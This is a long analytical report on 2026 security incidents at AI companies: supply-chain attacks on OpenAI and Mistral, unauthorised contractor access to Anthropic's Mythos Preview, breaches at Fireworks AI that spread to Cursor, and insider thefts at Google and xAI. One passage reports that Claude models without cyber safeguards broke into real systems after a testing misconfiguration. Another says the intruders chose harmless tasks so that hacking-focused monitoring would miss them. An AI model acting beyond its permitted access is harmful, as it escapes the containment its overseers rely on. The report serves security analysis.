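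The 2026 campaign started with a failed clean-up at Aqua Security, which makes a popular vulnerability scanner called Trivy. Aqua disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement took several days and Aqua didn't revoke all the old credentials at the same time. Aqua said the attackers could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). On 19 March the attackers released malicious versions of Trivy.

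Companies run Trivy inside their build systems, where it can reach many credentials. TeamPCP attacked tools from Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March, LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx on 27 March. It apparently got into LiteLLM using credentials from the Trivy attack. The LiteLLM compromise exposed cloud keys at more than 2,500 organisations, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (2026). It also led to a breach at Mercor, a supplier to AI companies.

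After Telnyx, the group paused and turned to making money from the credentials it had stolen. Vect, a new ransomware operation, announced a partnership with TeamPCP. Kenneth Hartman, an instructor at the SANS security training institute, reported the first confirmed Vect ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. Google found that TeamPCP made money through ransomware and extortion partners. Thieves with no interest in AI models can therefore still endanger a developer by selling its credentials to someone who wants the models.

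More attacks followed in the spring, including one on Lightning, a package for training AI models. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) attributes that attack to the same group. Then, on 11 May, the attackers exploited weak settings in TanStack's automated publishing process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (InfoQ, 2026).

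The packages came from TanStack's real publishing system, so they carried valid certificates of origin, and a customer who checked the certificates would have found nothing wrong. The malware was also a worm, which spread by using the credentials it found to infect more packages. By the next day, NewMaxx had counted at least 169 infected packages, including Mistral's.

Later in May, attackers used a poisoned extension for a popular code editor to steal private repositories from GitHub, as Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) describes. TeamPCP and another group, LAPSUS$, offered to sell the repositories for $95,000, according to The Hacker News (2026). Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, received a ransom demand after the TanStack attack.

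On 26 August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, who they allege were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. Police estimate that the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and that the group took over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, 2026). Hartman had already estimated 300 gigabytes in March, so the total after May may be well above that.

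Police and researchers describe the group differently. Australian police call it a highly organised syndicate, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Researchers cited by the Computer Crime Research Center describe a loose network of hackers who coordinate in chat channels and have held contests to compromise the most widely used package. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido thinks the group was not especially sophisticated, and that its strength was quickly using techniques that others had published. Its worm was a copy of one that unknown attackers released in 2025.

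The group's mistakes support Eriksen's view. A researcher discovered the LiteLLM attack because the malware badly disrupted his computer. The first malicious version of Telnyx didn't work because of a typo. If a group this careless could get into OpenAI's and Mistral's code, more capable criminals probably could too. The arrests may not reduce that risk much, because the malware is now public and Google expects others to imitate it.

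### OpenAI

The TanStack attack reached OpenAI through two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal repositories that the two employees could open. The attackers copied some credentials from those repositories, but OpenAI says they took no other information or code.

The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for phones and computers. The signature shows that a program comes from OpenAI, so a thief with a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates as what it called a precaution and did not specify whether they were among the stolen credentials. It found no malware signed with them.

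Mac users had until 12 June to update their apps. OpenAI kept the old Mac certificate valid until then because revoking it at once could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. Meanwhile, it worked with operating system makers to block new software signed with the old certificate.

OpenAI also isolated the two devices, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

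The attack might have failed if it had come slightly later. After an earlier incident involving Axios, another open-source library, OpenAI had started introducing settings that reject any package until it has been public for a minimum time. The two devices didn't yet have these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

OpenAI, the victim, gave this account two days after the attack. It confirmed that only credentials left the repositories, but it says only that it found no evidence of compromise to user data, production systems or intellectual property. There is little reason to doubt its main point, since an outside forensics firm took part in the investigation and TeamPCP doesn't appear to have offered any OpenAI files for sale. The group did offer files from Mistral and GitHub.

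### Mistral AI

Mistral was a victim of the worm and also helped to spread it. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the attack involved one developer's device and led to malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The nine npm versions did nothing because they referred to a file that didn't exist, but the Python version collected credentials from any Linux machine that loaded it. Both kinds were online for only a few hours on the night of 11 May.

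Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May and reported no effect on its "global infrastructure". The advisory covers the poisoned packages and does not mention stolen repositories.

TeamPCP claimed a much larger theft, offering about 450 internal Mistral repositories, roughly 5 gigabytes, for $25,000 in a forum post. It described them as code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models, including future projects. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the price was negotiable and that the group promised to sell to only one buyer, inviting Mistral to be that buyer. The group said it would publish everything if nobody paid within a week.

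Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted at the time that the post gave repository names but no files or technical proof. Mistral then confirmed to journalists that attackers had temporarily compromised a code-management system on 12 May, but said they had reached only non-critical repositories, outside its core code. It also denied any compromise of its hosted services, user data or research environments. According to Clubic, a Mistral spokesperson said that an extract the attackers had supplied contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

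The break-in is confirmed, but the number of repositories and the description of their contents come only from the sellers. The names in the post fit either version. Some, such as "mistral-inference-internal" and "mistral-finetune-internal", suggest code for running and adapting models. But Mistral already publishes open versions of its inference and fine-tuning code, and "xformers", also on the list, is the name of a public library. Other names suggest tools for finance, law and customer service. One, "pfizer-rfp-2025", seems to refer to a tender for the drug company Pfizer. The files could therefore embarrass Mistral's customers even if they contain little that a rival could use.

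The $25,000 asking price weakly supports Mistral's account. A complete set of a developer's training code ought to be worth far more to a competitor, and the same group helped offer GitHub's repositories for almost four times as much. But few competitors would risk buying stolen code on a criminal forum, so even valuable code might sell cheaply.

The one-week deadline passed with no confirmed public release of the files, and it isn't known whether anyone bought them. They came up again in mid-September, when a seller advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied anyone had broken into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) found that repository names in the new listing overlapped with those from May.

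The most likely explanation is that someone was reselling the May files. The seller could have been the original buyer, a member of the group or a scammer who had copied the old list. If the files were genuine, the promise to sell to only one buyer was worthless, and paying would have given Mistral no lasting benefit.

### What stood between the code and the weights

TeamPCP didn't advertise any weights, and its offer was so small that it almost certainly had none from a large model. Five gigabytes would hold at most 5 billion parameters at 8 bits each, with no room left for 450 repositories of code. A trillion-parameter model would need 200 times as much space. Even the 300 gigabytes that police attribute to the whole campaign, from more than 1,000 organisations, would hold less than a third of such a model.

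Developers normally keep code and weights in different places. Code stores are designed for small text files, while weights sit in bulk storage near the machines that train or run the model. An engineer with access to a model's code doesn't necessarily have access to its weights. In both cases the attackers started from employees' devices and got only as far as some or all of those employees' repositories. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers in its break-in also got no further than its GitHub repositories and related systems on GitHub, and the company hired Mandiant to audit that finding.

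Neither OpenAI nor Mistral has published details of how it separates code from weights, so outsiders can't tell how close the attackers came to the weights. The separation also depends on what is in the code, and OpenAI's repositories contained app-signing certificates and other credentials. If one had been a key to the storage that holds the weights, the attackers could have reached the weights without defeating any other defence, at least until OpenAI replaced the key.

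They would also have needed to act by hand, because the malware automatically collected small files of credentials and would not have singled out a model's weights to steal. They would have had to sort through the stolen credentials, work out what a particular key opened, and use it before the company cancelled it. TeamPCP took about three days to do this between its attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx. OpenAI had already replaced the credentials in the affected repositories when it published its response, within two days of the TanStack attack. Aqua took several days to replace its credentials in March, and the attackers got back in.

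A poisoned package would be more dangerous on the machines that train or serve a model, because those machines have to read the weights. The malware in LiteLLM and Telnyx tried to spread from one infected machine to every server in the same cluster, and AI developers do much of their work on clusters. No frontier developer has reported an infection on its training or serving machines, but the build systems and AI tools that TeamPCP attacked in March are much closer to those machines than an employee's laptop is.

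## Break-ins through contractors, suppliers and cloud hosts

A developer can lose control of a model through another company that tests, supplies or hosts it, even if no one breaks into the developer's own network. In April 2026 a small group used a contractor's access to query Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was open only to chosen partners, for about two weeks, but did not get its weights. In October, attackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, an inference provider (a company that runs AI models for customers). The first time, they reached what Fireworks called "incomplete models" belonging to some of its customers. No frontier developer has reported losing a model at Fireworks.

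### What each partner holds

An intruder who breaks into a partner's systems gets roughly the access that the partner needs for its own work. A company that only uses a model needs an API key, which lets its programs send prompts to the developer's machines. A thief who steals the key can use the model temporarily but doesn't get the weights. Contractors who write or rate training data also work through keys and accounts, but they may see more than a paying customer does, such as unreleased models and their internal names and addresses.

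Outside testers often get a model with its safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems after a configuration mistake in a third party's test environment gave them internet access. No intruder broke in during these incidents, but Anthropic was relying on another company's settings to contain the models, and a similar mistake could let strangers use a model without safeguards.

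Firms that sell tools for testing AI applications hold many customers' keys to AI providers. On 4 May 2026, one such firm, Braintrust, learned that hackers had broken into one of its Amazon cloud accounts and compromised the keys its customers had stored with it. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust found out from a report of suspicious behaviour and emailed its customers the next day.

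A cloud host has to hold a model's weights to run it. Hosts commonly put several customers on the same machines and separate them with containers, which isolate each customer's programs from everyone else's. Researchers at the security company Wiz spent a year testing this isolation at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, they uploaded malicious models to all three, broke out of their own container and reached other customers' private models, datasets and code.

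The three companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, concluded that containers are not a strong enough barrier between customers, because companies often misconfigure them and researchers keep finding new ways around them. Wiz's researchers were not criminals, but in 2024 they showed that a thief could reach private weights at a host without attacking the model's owner.

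Some hosts also neglect simpler precautions. The research firm SemiAnalysis published *Most neoclouds suck at security*, a study of smaller, specialised AI clouds, along with a free tool that checks operators' machines for outdated software with known vulnerabilities. A developer short of chips may still have to rent from such a host.

### From Mercor to Mythos Preview

The route to Mythos Preview began at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train and evaluate AI models and works with several leading developers. Attackers got into Mercor through the March compromise of the LiteLLM package. In Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), Alon Gal of the security company Hudson Rock says the package was compromised for only about 40 minutes.

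TeamPCP had poisoned LiteLLM, but a different group, LAPSUS$, used that compromise to attack Mercor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that LAPSUS$ chose Mercor deliberately and allegedly took around 4 terabytes, including job candidates' profiles and personal information. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. If the 4-terabyte figure is right, it is another sign that a frontier model's size alone wouldn't deter such gangs.

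Mercor also handles data from the developers it works for. The stolen data revealed the format of the web addresses Anthropic had used for earlier models. This information gave no access on its own, but it became useful on 7 April, two weeks after the LiteLLM attack, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fortune had revealed the model's existence before its announcement, after a security lapse left details of it in a publicly accessible database. A private channel on Discord, a chat service, specialised in finding information about unreleased models. Its members searched partly with bots, which scanned sites such as GitHub for details that developers had left unprotected.

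Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorized access on 21 April. It relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. This person worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Their contract work for a company that Bloomberg didn't name had already given them permission to use Anthropic's models and its software for evaluating them.

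On the day of the announcement, the group guessed the new model's address from the pattern in the Mercor data and used the contractor's access to get in. They probably needed both. An outsider with the right address would still have needed a valid login, and the contractor presumably had no reason to know the address, having no assignment that involved Mythos Preview.

The group then used the model regularly for two weeks. The person told Bloomberg that members wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. They built simple websites and avoided anything to do with cybersecurity, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration,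 which is strong evidence that the access was real.

It is weaker evidence about motives, since only the group knows what else it asked the model to do. But people who meant to make money from the access would be unlikely to have shown it to a reporter, because publicity was certain to end it. The group's choice of harmless tasks is more worrying, because Anthropic was most concerned about hacking, and monitoring that looks for hacking would not detect an intruder who builds websites.

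The same person also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. The reported screenshots and demonstration concern Mythos, and no second source has confirmed that the group could use the others.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The article also quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, who thought the break-in took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

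David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Fortune that Anthropic had shared the model with about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access. Sharing it that widely is a real risk, but the break-in reportedly happened through a contractor who evaluated models, so a shorter list of launch partners would not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random Discord group could get it. That doesn't follow, because the group had an insider's login, and other attackers would have needed one too.

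### What Anthropic's investigation found

The outcome seems to have appeared four months later, in Anthropic's August risk report. According to The Next Web's summary in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

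This is almost certainly the case that Bloomberg reported. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April, contractors were responsible, and Mythos Preview was reachable for roughly two weeks, the time from 7 to 21 April. The accounts differ on how the contractors got in. Bloomberg's source described a login and a guessed address, while Anthropic described a flaw and a key. Both could be true if the flaw let an evaluation account produce a key that worked for more models than it should have.

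Anthropic found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. This finding is credible even though Anthropic had the most to lose, because this kind of key doesn't give access to the files that hold the weights, and the group never claimed to have the weights.

The investigation also gives some support to the claim about other models, since the contractors used more than one model they weren't supposed to. The summary doesn't specify whether any of the others were unreleased.

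Mythos Preview was running without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so the group had a less guarded version than a customer would get. The 133 million contractor chats in the title suggest that this wasn't a special arrangement for a few testers. The access had been open for several weeks, starting before Mythos Preview became reachable through it, and Anthropic hadn't noticed.

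Once the tip arrived, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. That was fast, but without the tip the group might have kept access to the model much longer. The tip may have been a reporter's request for comment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the same document, points out that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

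### The first breach at Fireworks

Fireworks AI rents out computing power and access to hundreds of models, most of them open-weight. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026. Some customers also train models on its machines. Unlike the contractor in the Mythos case, a provider like this holds its customers' weights as well as their keys.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which are automated runs that score a model's answers, in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program loads when it starts, and companies often keep passwords and keys in them. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks at first found no evidence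 of access to models, training data or customers' queries.

That changed on 9 November, 34 days after the discovery. Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the investigation arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and now said that the intruder had also reached account and billing information. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes Fireworks as saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks explained that it had known only about the stored secrets when it published the first bulletin. The revision is a reason to be careful with any victim's early statement that it has found no evidence of theft, including those of OpenAI and Mistral in May.

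"Incomplete models" could mean that the intruder found checkpoints from training runs that were still in progress. It could also mean that the files were incomplete, for example because the intruder reached only some of the pieces into which a large model is usually split. A checkpoint from late in training could be valuable, but a model with some of its layers missing is close to useless. Fireworks also wrote of "impact" to the models, so it is unclear whether the intruder copied them or only had access to them.

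This incident came closer than any other in this period to a theft of unreleased weights. If the first meaning is right and the intruder copied the files, it was one, though the weights were stolen from customers of an inference provider and not from a frontier developer.

The investigators linked the breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money, according to Greig, but news reports don't name the group. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats* reports Fireworks's view that the motive may have been LLMjacking. The evidence fits that explanation, because the attackers took keys first. They probably came across customers' models incidentally.

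Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November, a series it named Black October. Most of the attacks targeted environment variables. Wiz found neither a common flaw nor enough evidence to blame one group for all of them. One of the victims, the hosting platform Zeabur, announced it would shut down as a result.

### The second breach and the question of weights

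On 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day they went through it to reach those machines and run a program for their own purposes. Fireworks noticed the same day, but the attackers had already accessed internal data, invoices, payment history, datasets and other AI-related data.

Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story, puts the number of files at tens of thousands, some of which contained customer data. Fireworks didn't say who was responsible. The timing suggests that the same group carried out both hacks, but other criminals were attacking similar companies that month, and the two entry points were quite different.

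It is less clear whether the attackers took weights in this second breach. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks's statement of 9 November lists model weights among the compromised information, along with datasets, descriptions of customers' resources and billing details without card numbers. Greig's account of the same statement mentions datasets and AI-related data but not weights.

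Weights were probably among the files, since AI companies commonly keep them on development machines, but neither account identifies whose weights they were. Fireworks serves open-weight models, so its engineers would naturally keep copies for testing, and a thief who took those would have gained nothing that wasn't already free to download. The loss would be much more serious if the files included a customer's private model.

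Fireworks AI's *Data security* had described fairly conventional protections: isolated networks for customers' workloads, reviews of outside vendors, and a rule that only a small number of staff can reach production systems, the machines that serve customers. The second breach bypassed that rule because the attackers entered through development machines that held customer data and that another company hosted. Development machines often get weaker protection than production systems because companies assume they hold nothing important.

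### Effects on Cursor, Notion and Uber

The damage spread furthest at Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX owns. Cursor used Fireworks both to train and to run models, and had given it a key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* sets out what the attacker did with the key:

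1. The attacker copied records of old sessions with Cursor's coding assistant, mostly from 2025. The key allowed only reading, but some of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
2. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's business tools, which held archived code, support messages and more credentials.
3. One stolen credential allowed the attacker to publish on Cursor's marketplace for extensions. On 29 October the attacker put up altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each user's computer.

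The altered extension was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that Cursor believes a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. The attack did not affect Anthropic's own systems or its official extension. Still, programmers install such extensions, and some of them may work for AI developers. The breach at a model host had led to the kind of software attack that got into OpenAI and Mistral.

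Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the company cancelled the Fireworks key, replaced the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services as a precaution, but the attackers already had the publishing credential by then. The session records came from fewer than 0.05% of users and the exposed credentials from fewer than 0.01% of customers, which shows how little data an attacker needs if it includes the right key.

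Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to categorize customers' conversations with its AI. The attackers got transcripts of some of these conversations. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most could not be traced to a customer. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November, nine days after detecting the second breach, and warned four days later that customer data might be involved.

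Uber lost personal data, including names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers, and is notifying almost 150,000 drivers. In its letter, Uber says an intruder used a supplier employee's login, which fits the first breach better than the second. An inference provider receives whatever data its customers process with AI, so criminals with no interest in weights still have reason to attack one for data unrelated to models, such as Uber's driver records.

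### Comparing the break-ins

In each case the intruder started with something of limited value that gave access to more than its owner had intended. The missing controls in the table are partly inferred from what the intruder could do, because the companies have published few technical details.

| Break-in | What the intruder held | What it led to | Missing control | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
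| Mercor | Access gained through LiteLLM | An alleged 4 terabytes, with the format of Anthropic's model addresses | A delay before installing new package versions | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview | A contractor's access and a guessed address | Use of an unreleased model | A separate permission for each model | An outsider |
| Fireworks, 6 October | Internal credentials | Secrets, datasets and "incomplete models" | Limits on how many customers' accounts one credential opens | Fireworks |
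| Fireworks, 24 October | Access to the cloud host | Development machines and customer data | Protection of the machines from their own host | Fireworks, the same day |
| Cursor | A read-only key held by Fireworks | Business tools, then the extension marketplace | Removal of credentials from stored records | Cursor, after the first thefts |

The Mythos case would have been the easiest to prevent. If Anthropic's systems had checked whether the contractor's work required the model, they would have refused the request even though it used the right address. Keeping the address secret was a weak defence, and it was no longer secret after the Mercor breach. The contractor's employer could not have fixed this alone, because only the developer decides which models a key can open.

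Host access is harder to defend against. A customer can give its staff narrow permissions and replace its keys often, but whoever controls the physical machines can usually get around the customer's software. The customer has to either trust the host or use hardware designed to prevent the host from reading what runs on it.

Detection at Fireworks worked reasonably well on 24 October, by the company's account, but the warning to customers was slow, and thieves can start using stolen keys quickly. Wiz traced two companies whose keys leaked through one of the affected platforms. In both cases someone tested the keys with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use began only on the fourth day in one case and after a week in the other. Someone then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours with one company's key.

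A platform that warned its customers on the first day could therefore have prevented most of the abuse, though not the initial copying. Help Net Security describes another group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms, so key owners can't count on noticing such tests. The Cursor key may have leaked in the first breach, which Fireworks had known about for 23 days when the altered extension appeared.

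### How a frontier developer's models differ

Most models at Fireworks are a different kind of asset from Mythos. A typical customer fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data, so a thief gains only what the customer added. Developers often store that addition as a separate file, which may be less than one per cent the size of the full model. Such a file is easy to copy and can reveal something about the customer's business, but it doesn't give a criminal abilities that nobody else has.

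A company such as Cursor is an exception, because it spends heavily on training models for its own product, and an unfinished version of one could be worth a lot to a competitor. But no report links Cursor to the "incomplete models", and the company's account of the attack covers session records, code and credentials. A coding model is also hardly comparable to one that its developer held back because it could break into operating systems.

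Frontier developers also have little reason to give their newest weights to a provider like Fireworks, because they run the models themselves or host them with one of the largest cloud companies. The Mythos case is a better guide to a break-in at one of their contractors or customers.

The second Fireworks breach is the better guide to the risk of weight theft. Frontier developers also rent machines for research, and an attacker who reached the checkpoints on those machines through the host would bypass the checks on the developer's own staff. The Fireworks attackers ran their own program on the machines, and Fireworks noticed within a day. Someone who wanted only the weights could copy the files without tying up the processors, but would depend on nobody noticing several terabytes leaving the network.

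## Insiders and the models that have leaked in full

Many of the defences against outsiders don't apply to an employee or approved user who copies a developer's files. The two best documented insider cases at large AI developers, those of Linwei Ding at Google and Xuechen Li at xAI, involved technical documents and source code. No public evidence suggests that either man took model weights. Three models have leaked in full from less guarded settings, and their developers could not get the copies back. The models were NovelAI's image generator in 2022, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model known as Miqu in 2024.

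### Why insiders are harder to catch

Most access controls check a person's identity and permissions, and an insider can pass both checks with legitimate access. An outsider with a stolen password often has to search for the valuable files, and may set off an alarm by logging in from a new place or opening systems that the real user never touches. An engineer already knows where the files are and may open them every day. Copying a checkpoint to another machine can be ordinary work, and a theft may differ from it only in where the copy ends up.

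Large companies also have too much activity to inspect by hand. The Wire China, a business magazine that covered Ding's trial, reports that Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless event in 10,000, it would produce 600 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more thefts.

Insiders are at a large disadvantage because their employer knows who they are. It has their address, a signed contract and logs under their names, so it can sue them or call the police. This probably deters most employees, but not someone who plans to leave the country or expects the theft to look like work. It also didn't deter the contractor whose login gave a Discord group access to Mythos Preview.

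### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of chips to train one large model. While employed there, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, and later founded his own company, Zhisuan. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system.

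He had been copying Google's documents since May 2022. According to The Wire China, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded 129 files on 21 May and had uploaded nearly 600 by July. The files eventually came to more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors argued that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets.

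Google failed to detect this for a long time, partly because pasting removed the labels its monitoring relied on, such as a document's author and original folder. In early December 2023 the company noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was planning to recruit colleagues. An investigator called Ding, who was in China and denied having another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

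Meanwhile, an intern was swiping Ding's badge in California to make it look as if he was at the office. Google had records that placed his badge and his laptop on different continents but didn't compare them. It acted only in the last days of December, nineteen months after the first upload, when an outsider told it about the Beijing presentation. It then suspended his access within an hour. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

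Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows such cases, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems harsh as a judgement of its failure to spot the copying, which was hard to detect, but fair for its response in December, when it knew of a suspicious upload and accepted Ding's word. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* says Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so this must have been after he signed the statement on the 8th.

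A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing them.

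On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. The fine was $25,000 according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*, counts five Chinese entities.

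The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Both descriptions fit the evidence, since Ding copied files for almost a year but prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the trade secrets to anyone.

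The jury found that Ding stole information about Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates them. The case did not involve model weights. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from those documents. Stolen weights would need much less interpretation, but their size would have made them much harder to take this way. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, Ding's 14,000 pages would come to 14 gigabytes, about one seventieth of the size of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits.

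### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later. On 1 August he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything.

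xAI found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect data leaving the company. That was 17 days after the upload, much faster than Google, although the files had already gone. Li had allegedly renamed and compressed them and deleted his system logs. According to xAI, he admitted all this in two meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement.

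Even then, xAI couldn't confirm that it had recovered the files. It says Li changed the password of the most important account on the day he received its demand letter, and a week later said he couldn't remember the new one. The company then found other accounts that he hadn't mentioned.

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer worried that complying could incriminate him in a possible criminal case. This seems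 to be the latest reported ruling against Li himself, so no court has yet decided whether he stole trade secrets.

xAI has lost its separate case against OpenAI. Lin dismissed a first version in February 2026. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her as writing that Li and another engineer, Fraiture, had moved source code to their personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told them to. In June she dismissed the revised version for good, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to share secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Courthouse News reports that the engineer accused of uploading xAI's entire code base, evidently Li, had his OpenAI job offer withdrawn.

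Li probably didn't take model weights. xAI's complaint lists weights among the company's trade secrets, but describes what he took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies", and later accounts mention source code. If he had taken the weights of its flagship model, xAI would have had a strong reason to say so in the lawsuit, though it might also have wanted to keep the loss quiet.

### Bribery and recruitment by criminals

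Neither Ding nor Li appears to have worked for a criminal gang. Both were changing jobs, and the files could have helped them in the next one. No public report from 2026 describes criminals bribing a frontier developer's employee to copy weights. This is fairly weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because both sides would hide a successful bribe and a company that discovered one might not announce it.

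Criminals recruit insiders in other industries. LAPSUS$, the group that later attacked Mercor, advertised in 2022 for employees of telecoms and software companies who would sell it access. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' data, then demanded $20 million to keep quiet.

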